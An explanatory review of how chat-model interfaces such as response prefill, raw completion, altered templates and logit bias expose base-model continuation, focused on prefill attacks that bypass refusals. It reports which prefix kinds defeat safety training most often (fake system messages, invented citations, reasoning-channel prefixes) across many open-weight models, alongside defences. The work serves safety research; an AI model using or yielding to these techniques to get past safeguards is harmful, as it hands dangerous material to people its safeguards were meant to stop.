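# Deployment interfaces that expose continuation behaviour in chat models

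## What does a chat interface add to a model that predicts text?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer as an assistant. When a user types a request, the model replies in a set manner or refuses. It produces either response by predicting how a piece of text continues. The developer adds the format of a conversation, in which speakers take turns, partly through training and partly through the software between the user and the model.

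Most people use a chat model only through its chat format, but some product interfaces let a caller (the person or program that sends requests to the model) bypass or alter that format. Depending on the interface, a caller can write the first words of the reply, send plain text with no conversation around it, change the format, read the probabilities behind each word, or train the model further. With this kind of access, a chat model may behave much as it did before it was trained as an assistant. Researchers and software developers have ordinary uses for this behaviour, and people who want to get past a refusal also use it.

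### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that make up its fixed vocabulary. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, a study of how chat formats affect safety training, set out the procedure in a few symbols. Given a sequence of n tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p(· | x₁, …, xₙ)

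A sampling rule then picks one token. It may take the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence, and the model computes a new distribution from the n + 1 tokens. This repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

This loop doesn't record who wrote each token. Words the user typed, markers the software inserted and words the model generated all enter the next computation in the same way. For the model to treat some words as a request and others as its own reply, the tokens themselves have to indicate which are which.

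### From base model to chat model

Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. A model that has had only this pre-training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given "Write a short poem about rain," it might produce a poem, or it might produce a second exercise if the sentence looks like part of a school worksheet. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to respond to an instruction by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding context around it, or answering it in a way that people don't much like.

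A base model can act as an assistant if the text before it makes an assistant's reply the most likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, puts the request in the human's turn and lets the model complete the assistant's. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the request, so that a helpful reply would continue the pattern. Lin and colleagues used only three examples and a system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the conversation. Base models prompted this way matched or beat some tuned models, including Llama-2-70b-chat, on a test set of 1,000 instructions. These were 2023 models, and the result may not hold for current ones.

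Besides prompting the model, developers adjust its parameters in post-training to produce the chat model, usually in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, trains the model to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes replies more likely when a second model, which approximates human preferences, scores them highly. Safety tuning uses the same methods to make the model likely to refuse harmful requests.

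Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Anthropic, think of post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can write. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. A narrower point matters for interfaces, and it does not depend on this account. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly published models, states, "All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens."

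### How messages become one sequence

A program that calls a chat model normally sends a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. The model cannot read a list. A chat template, the fixed pattern for that model, turns the list into a single token sequence, and it does so with role tokens, which are special tokens that mark whose turn begins or ends. Jiang and colleagues write the sequence for a single request as

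x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces end to end, b opens a turn, r₁ names the user, m is the message, e closes the turn and r₂ names the assistant. The sequence breaks off right after r₂, at the point in the conversation where the assistant is about to speak. After post-training on thousands of conversations in exactly this shape, the likeliest thing to come next is a reply.

The markers are a convention that varies between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they descend from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. The markers are also of little use with a model that has never trained on them. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models say their base models do not know the chat template, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 base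 model with 1.7 billion parameters produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. This result fits the developers' description, but it comes from only one small model.

Some templates include much more than two speakers. OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models lists five roles, plus "channels" that separate the model's reasoning from its final answer. An ordinary input to gpt-oss ends with the assistant's header, and the model starts by generating the name of a channel. If asked for a poem about rain, it would typically open a message in the reasoning channel, plan a little, close that message, open another in the final channel, and then write the poem. The model generates all of those markers itself. Chat models predict role tokens as well as read them, which matters once a caller can move the point where prediction starts.

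### One request, four calls

The table shows the poem request in four kinds of call to the same chat model. It leaves out any system message and the token that opens every sequence.

| Call | What the model receives, in order | In symbols | Where sampling begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Opening of the user's turn, "Write a short poem about rain.", end of turn, opening of the assistant's turn | b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ | At the start of the assistant's turn |
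| Prefilled chat | The same, followed by "Grey morning, and" | b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s | After "and", inside the poem's first line |
| Raw completion | "Write a short poem about rain." | m | After the full stop, with no turn open |
| Altered template | Opening of the user's turn, the request, end of turn | b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e | After the user's turn, with no assistant's turn open |

In an ordinary call, the model generates every word of the reply, including any greeting, title or refusal at the start. With a response prefill, the caller supplies the start of the assistant's last turn (s in the table), the software leaves that turn unclosed, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face recommends the technique for getting replies in a strict data format. Each word the model generates depends on the earlier words, whoever wrote them, so a reply that starts as a data record is likely to continue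 as one.

A raw completion endpoint takes plain text, without roles, and returns its continuation. vLLM's *openai compatible server*, the manual for a widely used program that serves open models, shows both chat and completion calls to the same tuned Llama 3 model. The chat call contains a user message to classify, and the completion call contains the beginning of a sentence about robots to continue. A chat model's response to the bare poem request is harder to predict here than in the first two rows. It may well write a poem, because the tuning is still in its weights, or it may instead continue the request by adding requirements, such as four lines and a rhyme. A caller who knows the interface would type the first line of a poem instead of requesting one.

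The altered template in the last row drops the tokens that announce the assistant. According to Hugging Face, a model may then continue the user's message instead of replying to it, although some models' templates have no such tokens. *Magpie* (2024) takes this much further to generate training data. It sends a tuned model such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the opening of a user's turn, with no message in it. The model writes a plausible user request and ends the turn, and repeating the call produces a large set of instructions. The method works even for models whose developers excluded users' words from the training objective, so that the models were never tuned to predict them.

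In these cases, a chat model shows continuation behaviour, which means it extends the given text as a base model would instead of answering it as the assistant. *Magpie* is a pure example, while prefill is mixed because the model extends words it did not choose but its output is still part of the assistant's turn.

### Why tuning leaves the ability in place

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Tuning can therefore make a continuation so improbable that sampling practically never produces it, but cannot remove it from the model. Many sampling rules do discard improbable tokens outright. It is therefore useful to know where in a reply tuning changes these probabilities, and by how much.

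Lin and colleagues measured this on pairs of base and chat models. They had the chat model write a reply, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned manner and refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"), and the two models differed less as the reply went on. In the poem, the tuning would probably show in a polite opening phrase and hardly at all in the third line about puddles.

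The method favours agreement because the base model is given the chat model's text. After the first few words, it is already continuing an assistant's reply, so the figures are weak evidence of what it would have written alone. But a prefill creates the same situation, so the result is informative for interfaces even where it overstates how shallow tuning is.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the matter with an identity from probability theory. For a prompt x, an opening c and the rest of the reply y,

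p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

A model's response depends on how likely the model is to open in a particular way and how it continues after that opening. A comparison of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics found that the difference between them peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Training raised the probability of the favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Most of the change was in how likely the model was to choose that opening, and a caller who supplies the opening bypasses that choice.

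However, these were not chat models. They went straight from pre-training to mathematics problems, without example conversations or safety tuning, and that difference seems to matter. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) found much the same pattern for reinforcement learning. More than 83% of token positions hardly changed under one method and more than 98% under another, and where probabilities did change, they mostly shifted among tokens that were already candidates in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the reply. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, so the claim that tuning affects only the first few words of their replies is too strong, though its effect is probably greatest there.

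Removing the chat template does not restore the original base model either. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and chat models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Base models disclaimed in 12% of answers, chat models without their template in 36%, and chat models with it in 53%. The assistant's manner evidently comes partly from the chat model's weights and partly from the template's role tokens. Claims of inner experience followed a different pattern, appearing in 5.5% of answers from base models, 1% from chat models with the template, and 15% from chat models without it. The study has a single author, covers no model larger than 9 billion parameters, and relies on another language model as judge, though Maczan checked 87 of its ratings by hand. If the pattern holds, a chat model without its template only approximates what a base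 model would do, and its behaviour differs from that of both the base model and the templated chat model in ways nobody designed.

### What the caller controls

Prefill, raw completion and template changes all alter the tokens that come before sampling starts, but to different extents. A prefill adds words to one turn and leaves the rest of the format to the provider. A caller can also write a complete earlier assistant turn that the model never produced, called a full-turn prefill, and ordinary message lists often allow this. An altered template changes the markers for every message that passes through it. A raw completion endpoint lets the caller write the whole sequence, and if it also converts typed markers into role tokens, the caller can reproduce every other row of the table.

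Other interfaces leave those tokens unchanged and let the caller read or adjust the output distribution. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token at one position. If "skies" has a probability of 0.5 after "Grey", its log-probability is about −0.69. Reading log-probabilities doesn't change the poem, but it shows how close the choice between tokens was. How much a caller can read depends on the implementation. For example, OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint*, part of an open toolkit for running models, returns only the chosen token's log-probability. To change the distribution, the caller can use logit bias, a number added to a token's score before sampling. Under plain sampling, a bias of k multiplies that token's odds by eᵏ. A bias of 2 would raise the probability of "skies" from 0.5 to about 0.88, and a large negative bias on "rain" would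 keep the word out of a poem about rain.

A fine-tuning API lets the caller change the model's weights. The provider trains its model further on the caller's examples and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. A prefill or a bias lasts for one call, whereas fine-tuning changes how the model answers every later call, including ordinary ones. For example, if a caller trains the model on enough poems that start without a greeting, it will stop starting its replies with one.

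Jiang and colleagues observe that a chat format constrains the model but not the user. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the interface determines how far the user can depart from the format. In tests of commercial models, they could alter the format with GPT-3.5 but not with Gemini or Claude, whose interfaces did not allow it. They could still place text at the start of the assistant's turn in all three. Providers can therefore open or close each control separately, and can limit one to vetted researchers or paying customers. Developers differ on which controls to offer and to whom. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer makes this decision for all controls and all users at once, on the day of release.

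## Why does writing the first words of a reply change the rest of it?

A chat model predicts each token from the earlier ones in the same way whether the model or the caller wrote them, so a caller who writes the opening of a reply changes the input to every later step. This may matter little in a poem about rain, where many first lines would work. It matters much more when the opening determines what kind of reply follows, as the first words of a refusal usually do.

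### Partial turns and full turns

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define prefill by the point where sampling starts. Let x be the request, including its template tokens, and let s₁, …, s_k be the caller's text. The model samples nothing for the first k positions of the reply. Its first free choice is

yₖ₊₁ ~ p(· | x, s₁, …, sₖ)

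and it generates the rest in the usual way. With k = 0 this is an ordinary call. If the comma and each word of "Grey morning, and" count as one token, then k = 4 and the model takes over at the fifth token. The prefix can also be much longer. *J-Anchor*, a study of how to defend models against prefill, includes "deep" prefills of several sentences, and *J-Anchor* (2026) uses the same definition with positions counted from the start of the request.

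In a chat interface that supports prefill, the caller puts the first words of the reply in an assistant-role message at the end of the message list. Anthropic's earlier text-completion interface needed no special arrangement because the caller wrote the whole conversation as one string and could stop partway through the assistant's line.

Anthropic's interface returned an error if a prefill ended in a space. Anthropic's guide gives no reason, but many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so a trailing space splits the next token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that when supplied text stopped inside a token, every model in the study gave the correct continuation at most a hundredth of the probability it would otherwise have had, and accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points.

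A full-turn prefill differs from a response prefill in that the caller closes the assistant's turn and adds a new user message:

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ w ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m′ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here w is the turn the caller wrote and m′ is the new message. The model reads w as part of the conversation's history, but it generates all of m′, including the first word. The caller can write w because many chat interfaces store nothing between calls. With Anthropic's API, for example, the caller sends the whole conversation each time and can write the earlier assistant messages.

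Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes partial-turn from full-turn prefill because the model's public interface accepts only full-turn prefill. Anthropic kept partial-turn prefill, which it calls the more powerful technique, for an automated auditor, a second model that probes the first for bad behaviour. It told the model that scored the transcripts not to count the results as opportunities for real misuse. It separately measured how Opus 4.6 behaved after the auditor had inserted complete harmful turns in Opus 4.6's voice.

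Full-turn prefill is also used to test models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation built on 500 transcripts in which an assistant has already taken misaligned actions. The tested model receives a transcript as its own history, and the researchers observe whether it continues the misaligned actions or reports them.

### Ordinary uses of a fixed opening

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, promoted prefill as a "unique ability" for steering replies, fixing their format and keeping the model in character. The main example asks for a product's name, size, price and colours in JSON, a data format that programs can parse. A later version of the guide shows the reply with and without prefill. Without it, Claude introduced the JSON with a sentence, wrapped it in code formatting and ended with an offer of help. When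 the caller supplied only the opening brace, the output started at the first field and stopped at the closing brace. The calling program then has to put the opening brace back before it parses the result.

A single character can have this effect because greetings almost never follow an opening brace in the text that models learn from. The brace makes a data record very likely, but it does not guarantee the right fields. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends ensuring those with structured outputs, a feature that constrains the reply to a given schema.

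In the role-play example, Claude has played Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns when it receives a picture of a muddy shoe and starts its answer "As an AI assistant". If the caller begins Claude's turn with the detective's name in brackets, it answers as Holmes. Anthropic also suggested a way to get only the choice in answer to a multiple-choice question, which is to supply the start of the answer and limit the output to one token. Anthropic claims in its guides that a few prefilled sentences can "vastly improve" performance in some cases, but it gives only examples, not measurements.

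A caller can use a prefill to resume an interrupted answer by sending back the text the model had produced before the connection broke. The model then continues from there. If that text splits into the same tokens as before, the model receives the same sequence it would have had without the interruption, so the prefill doesn't affect what comes next.

Anthropic also lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as a past use of prefill. If a model refused a harmless chemistry question, the caller could write the start of an answer, and the model would probably finish it. The same technique can bypass refusals that the developer intended.

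### The shallow-alignment account

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning changes a base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its output, just enough to start a refusal. They called this shallow safety alignment, and most later work starts from their explanation. They credit earlier work, including Lin and colleagues' finding that base and chat models differ less as a reply goes on. Their own contribution was to test the idea on harmful requests and connect it to several known attacks.

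"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that tuned models usually begin refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. This suggested that training could take a shortcut. If those few words are enough to produce a refusal, training only has to make them likely.

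Qi and colleagues prefilled base models, which had no safety tuning, with the start of a refusal. When there was no prefill, GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the answers from the Llama-2-7B base model and 85.4% of those from Gemma-7B as harmful. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pre-training alone had made harmful answers unlikely after those words. When the reply began with just "I apologize", the rate was about 14% for both base models but zero for the tuned models, so tuning had evidently changed more than the opening of the reply.

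The second test compared tuned and base models one token at a time. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 instructions, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed, and gave both models the first k − 1 tokens of each answer. They then measured how far apart the two predictions for token k were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_tuned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · log [ p_tuned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

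The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the tuned model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 1.54. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005.

For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. This is stronger evidence about prefill than Lin and colleagues' comparison, which used text the chat model had written itself, because these harmful answers came from a third model and resemble what a caller might supply. But the test covered only two pairs of models, both small and now old.

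Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example replies, and nobody naturally writes a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for replies it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates the start of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises what would follow.

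### A toy calculation

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. Suppose that, given a certain harmful request, a chat model starts with a compliant opening with probability 0.001. After such an opening it complies 95% of the time, and after any other opening it never does. In an ordinary call, the chance of compliance is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.00095

or about 1 in 1,050. If the caller writes the compliant opening, the first factor disappears and the chance is 0.95, a thousand times higher. Under these assumptions, the ratio is always one divided by the probability of the opening. Training that makes the opening rarer therefore improves the result in ordinary use and does nothing against prefill:

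| Model | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of compliance after it | Compliance in an ordinary call | Compliance with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 0.95 |
| Opening made ten times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.000095 | 0.95 |
| Continuation made less likely | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

A safety test that uses only ordinary calls would show both changes as improvements but would not reveal that one of them leaves the model vulnerable to prefill. Repeated ordinary calls can also partly substitute for prefill. A caller who makes 1,000 independent ordinary calls to the first model has about a 61% chance of getting at least one compliant reply. Qi and colleagues include vulnerability to repeated sampling with varied settings among the weaknesses that shallow alignment explains.

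Real models differ from this sketch in at least two ways. First, the 95% is an average over openings the model would have chosen, and a caller's opening may be less like what the model usually writes. Struppek and colleagues found that openings differ widely in how often they work. Second, a reply that starts as a refusal can still turn into a harmful answer later.

### What later work confirmed and changed

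*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training would concentrate on early tokens even when the examples are whole refusals. Under the standard training loss, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a later word already has a probability of 0.99, because refusals tend to continue predictably, the push is 0.01. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to start a refusal, because the base model can already finish one.

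They checked the premise on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. For base models of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of reply. Their theorem assumes that this probability approaches 1. It did not, but they argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the model learns more from early tokens but doesn't show that it learns almost nothing from later ones.

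*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get more training signal because of their position. They influence every later prediction and so collect signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own. An experiment by Qi and colleagues seems to fit Lyu and colleagues' account better. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mix of ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, with replies to the latter that start a harmful answer, then break off and refuse. Divergence from the base model then rose at positions well past the first few tokens. The model can apparently learn at late positions when the correct next word is one it doesn't expect. The experiment does not rule out some effect of position.

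Lyu and colleagues also inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal already in progress and let the model continue. The reply could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. A caller needs prefill to do this, because the refusal and the passage together form the fixed text that the model continues. A model trained to protect only its first twenty tokens would still be vulnerable to passages inserted later.

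Other results suggest that shallowness is not a fixed property of chat models. The supervised fine-tuning in *Sparse but Critical* changed probabilities throughout the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's tendency to refuse can be recovered deep inside a harmful answer, which suggests that tuning leaves some trace there even when the output does not show it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which repeats the token-by-token comparison on a model trained to reason about safety, found high divergence from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests and low divergence on general requests. That result comes from the developers of the training method. High divergence also shows only that the two models predict different tokens, not that the tuned model is refusing.

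*ShallowDefend* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Its model writes an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. The researchers compared versions with and without safety training. The difference between them spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. Training had moved the sensitive point later in the output, but the two versions still converged after the decision.

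The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings but does not establish that post-training alters only style. That seems right. Explaining prefill requires only the narrower claim that, in many chat models, a large part of the tendency to refuse depends on how the reply starts.

### When the model reasons before it answers

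Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses one special token to open the reasoning and another to separate it from the answer. The researchers add the opening token to the end of the chat template, as a small developer-written prefill that makes the model always start by reasoning.

The caller's text can now go in more than one place. It can start the reasoning, which the model then completes before writing its own answer. It can also start the answer, after reasoning that the caller has either written or left empty. Sometimes the text ends up before the reasoning, as when Struppek and colleagues closed the reasoning at once and added their prefix, but recent Qwen3 models mostly went on to reason anyway.

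When Struppek and colleagues put the text at the start of the reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking often wrote harmful material there and then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a successful attack because the material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly recovered, explaining in the reasoning why the request was not allowed and then refusing in the answer. They were far less resistant when the caller left the reasoning channel empty and wrote the start of the final answer.

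Skipping the reasoning also lowers performance on harmless tasks. The larger gpt-oss model scored 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems, but with an empty reasoning channel and a prefilled answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefix. The prefix had replaced steps the model would have used to find the solution.

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) tested three reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Unlike Struppek and colleagues, it found that text placed in the reasoning alone had no effect. Adding invented reasoning to a prefix on the answer made the prefix more effective on the two vulnerable models. The results may differ partly because Struppek and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model writes something harmful in its reasoning and then refuses, which would be a failure if only the answer counted.

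Reasoning could give a model time to reconsider a bad start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested this by cutting off models' own reasoning at different points and sampling eight final answers from each. Even a very short stretch of reasoning usually settled whether the model would refuse, and further reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Turning reasoning on did not improve the balance between harmful answers and needless refusals either. The gpt-oss results show that some models do recover from a bad start, so recovery probably depends on how a developer trains the reasoning. While Anthropic still offered prefill, it did not allow it together with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

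## How often does prefill defeat a refusal, and can training prevent it?

The toy calculation assumed 95% compliance after a compliant opening, and measurements on real models often come close to that. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published what they describe as the largest study of prefill attacks to date, covering 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. They obtained harmful answers from every model. Several defences cut the compliance rate sharply in their developers' own tests, but those tests mostly used prefixes that nobody had adapted to defeat the defences.

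### How the tests worked

Struppek and colleagues took 179 requests from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful questions that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefixes, with five versions of each of 23 kinds. Some were simple agreements to help. Others imitated a message from the system that runs the model, cited invented research on the topic, or looked like the start of a set of instructions. A few scrambled the text. A publicly available model without working refusals wrote most of the prefixes, so an attacker needs little skill to produce them. None of the 23 kinds required knowing which model would receive it.

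Two other models graded the replies without seeing the prefix. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone cause harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. In the main results, a reply counts as a success only if gpt-oss-safeguard scores it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labels it harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack gets such a reply.

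Struppek and colleagues calculate this rate in two ways. Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five versions of prefix kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. For N requests,

best single kind = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵣ S(r, a)

any kind = (1/N) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

The first rate describes an attacker who uses one kind of prefix for every request, and the second describes an attacker who tries all 115 prefixes on each request. For example, if there are two requests and each can be defeated only by a different kind of prefix, the first rate is 50% and the second is 100%. The baseline was 115 attempts at each request with no prefix.

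### Success rates by model and prefix

In 115 calls without a prefix, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, and most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high rates. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably without a prefix, but the best single kind of prefix still succeeded on more than 90% of requests with Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The rate was also above 90% for DeepSeek-R1, and it was 74% for GLM-4.7. When the attacker could try every kind of prefix, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the recent models. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next resisted prefill best, with success rates of about 32% for the best single kind and 75% for any kind.

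Success depended heavily on the content of the prefix. Averaged over six large recent models, prefixes that imitated a system message succeeded on 73.7% of requests, and those with invented citations on 67.5%. A general statement of willingness to help succeeded on only 19.6%, rising to 47.1% if it also named the topic of the request. Scrambled prefixes mostly failed. The shallow-alignment account, which traces refusal to the first few tokens, therefore needs some qualification for current models. They often still refuse after a few agreeable words, and a prefix works better when it also introduces the subject.

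Larger models were generally no more resistant to prefill attacks than smaller ones from the same family. In one family of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger models were less resistant. Struppek and colleagues suspect that training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

With OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, an attacker who tried every kind of general prefix succeeded on 25% of requests when the prefix was at the start of the reasoning, and on at least 99% when it was in the final answer after an empty reasoning channel. Struppek and colleagues then wrote tailored prefixes for gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking, the two models that had best resisted general ones. For gpt-oss, a prefix in the reasoning channel tailored to how the model reasons succeeded on 92.2% of requests. The harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, against 1,754 for general prefixes with empty reasoning.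 For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefix raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, or to 83.8% when the attacker also ended the reasoning early. Struppek and colleagues say they achieved these results without extensive prompt engineering.

### The quality of the answers

A prefill attack that gets an answer may still make that answer worse. General prefixes with empty reasoning lowered gpt-oss's score on mathematics problems by at least 10 percentage points, but the tailored prefix, which kept some reasoning, lowered it by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next's score fell little or not at all with most prefixes.

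Struppek and colleagues also compared the harmful answers obtained by prefill with those from "abliterated" versions of the same models, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. For each request, they took the highest-scoring answer from each method and used GPT-5.2 to judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. The prefill answer won in 86.9% of cases with gpt-oss, but the abliterated model's answer won in 85.8% with Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% with Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefill can therefore work as well as removing the safeguards or clearly worse, depending on the model. The comparison is preliminary, and editing the weights may have made some models less capable.

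### What a judged success says about harm

A success in these tests means that two automated graders rated a text as harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be largely correct because the same models answer harmless questions accurately. That is plausible, but the requests mainly asked for general information and needed little reasoning. Answers to a specialised chemistry problem, where one wrong step could ruin the result, might be less accurate. The success rate also doesn't measure whether a reader could have found the same information elsewhere or had the skill and materials to use it.

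Grading errors matter more when each request gets more attempts. Suppose the graders wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as successes and their errors were independent. With five attempts, a request would count as a success about 5% of the time even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 115 attempts, the figure would be about 69%. Requiring two graders to agree reduces this problem, and so does comparing the result with 115 ordinary calls. But a plain refusal is easier to grade than a reply that begins in the middle of a compliant answer, so this comparison may not reveal every error. A manual inspection found a few mistakes in both directions, but Struppek and colleagues don't think these affected the overall trends.

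The rates are therefore better evidence of how models and prefixes differ than of how much danger prefill adds. They also depend on whether users can see the model's reasoning, because some attacks counted as successes produce harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. Anyone running an open-weight model can read that reasoning, but a hosted service could hide it.

These results concern text at the start of the last turn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, reports that the model was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5 to full-turn prefill, which supplies complete earlier turns. The score excludes partial-turn prefill because customers could not use it, so it doesn't measure how Opus 4.6 would respond if partial-turn prefill became available again.

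### Training a model to recover from a bad opening

The most direct defence is the extra training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, on replies that start a harmful answer and then refuse. For a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, it raises

log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

In half of these examples k is zero, and in the others it varies up to 100 tokens.

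Before this training, prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded on about 42% of requests. Afterwards, it succeeded on about 3%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57% to under 5%. The training lowered the model's win rate on ordinary requests by only about two percentage points. However, the test prefixes were similar to those used in training, since they were also openings of harmful answers and their lengths were within the same range. The test did not include prefixes that someone had designed after studying the new model.

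Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use the same idea as one part of a defence against abliteration. That attack compares a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, treats the difference as a "refusal direction", and edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along it. INSEP trains a small set of additional weights to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along this direction, which leaves the attacker with a poor estimate of what to remove. Its training objective has four terms:

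L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P

Here d measures how separable the two kinds of prompt are, and d₀ is its value before training. R and C preserve the original model's correct refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and the λ values set the weight of each term. For the prefill term P, INSEP places a randomly chosen agreeable opening after a harmful request at each step and trains the model to produce the refusal that the original model gave without that opening.

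On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefill fell from 0.101 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at about 78%, and needless refusals rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The low starting score means the attack was already weak on this model. The attack used an agreeable opening, which was much less effective than more elaborate prefixes in Struppek and colleagues' tests.

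Three methods without a prefill term made Qwen2.5-7B more vulnerable to prefill than it had been with no defence, with harm scores of 0.200, 0.302 and 0.528. Protecting a model against changes to its weights evidently does not protect it against prefill. A fourth method, latent adversarial training, reduced the score to 0.002, lower than INSEP's, but the share of the model's responses that directly answered the question fell from 98.7% to 83.3%.

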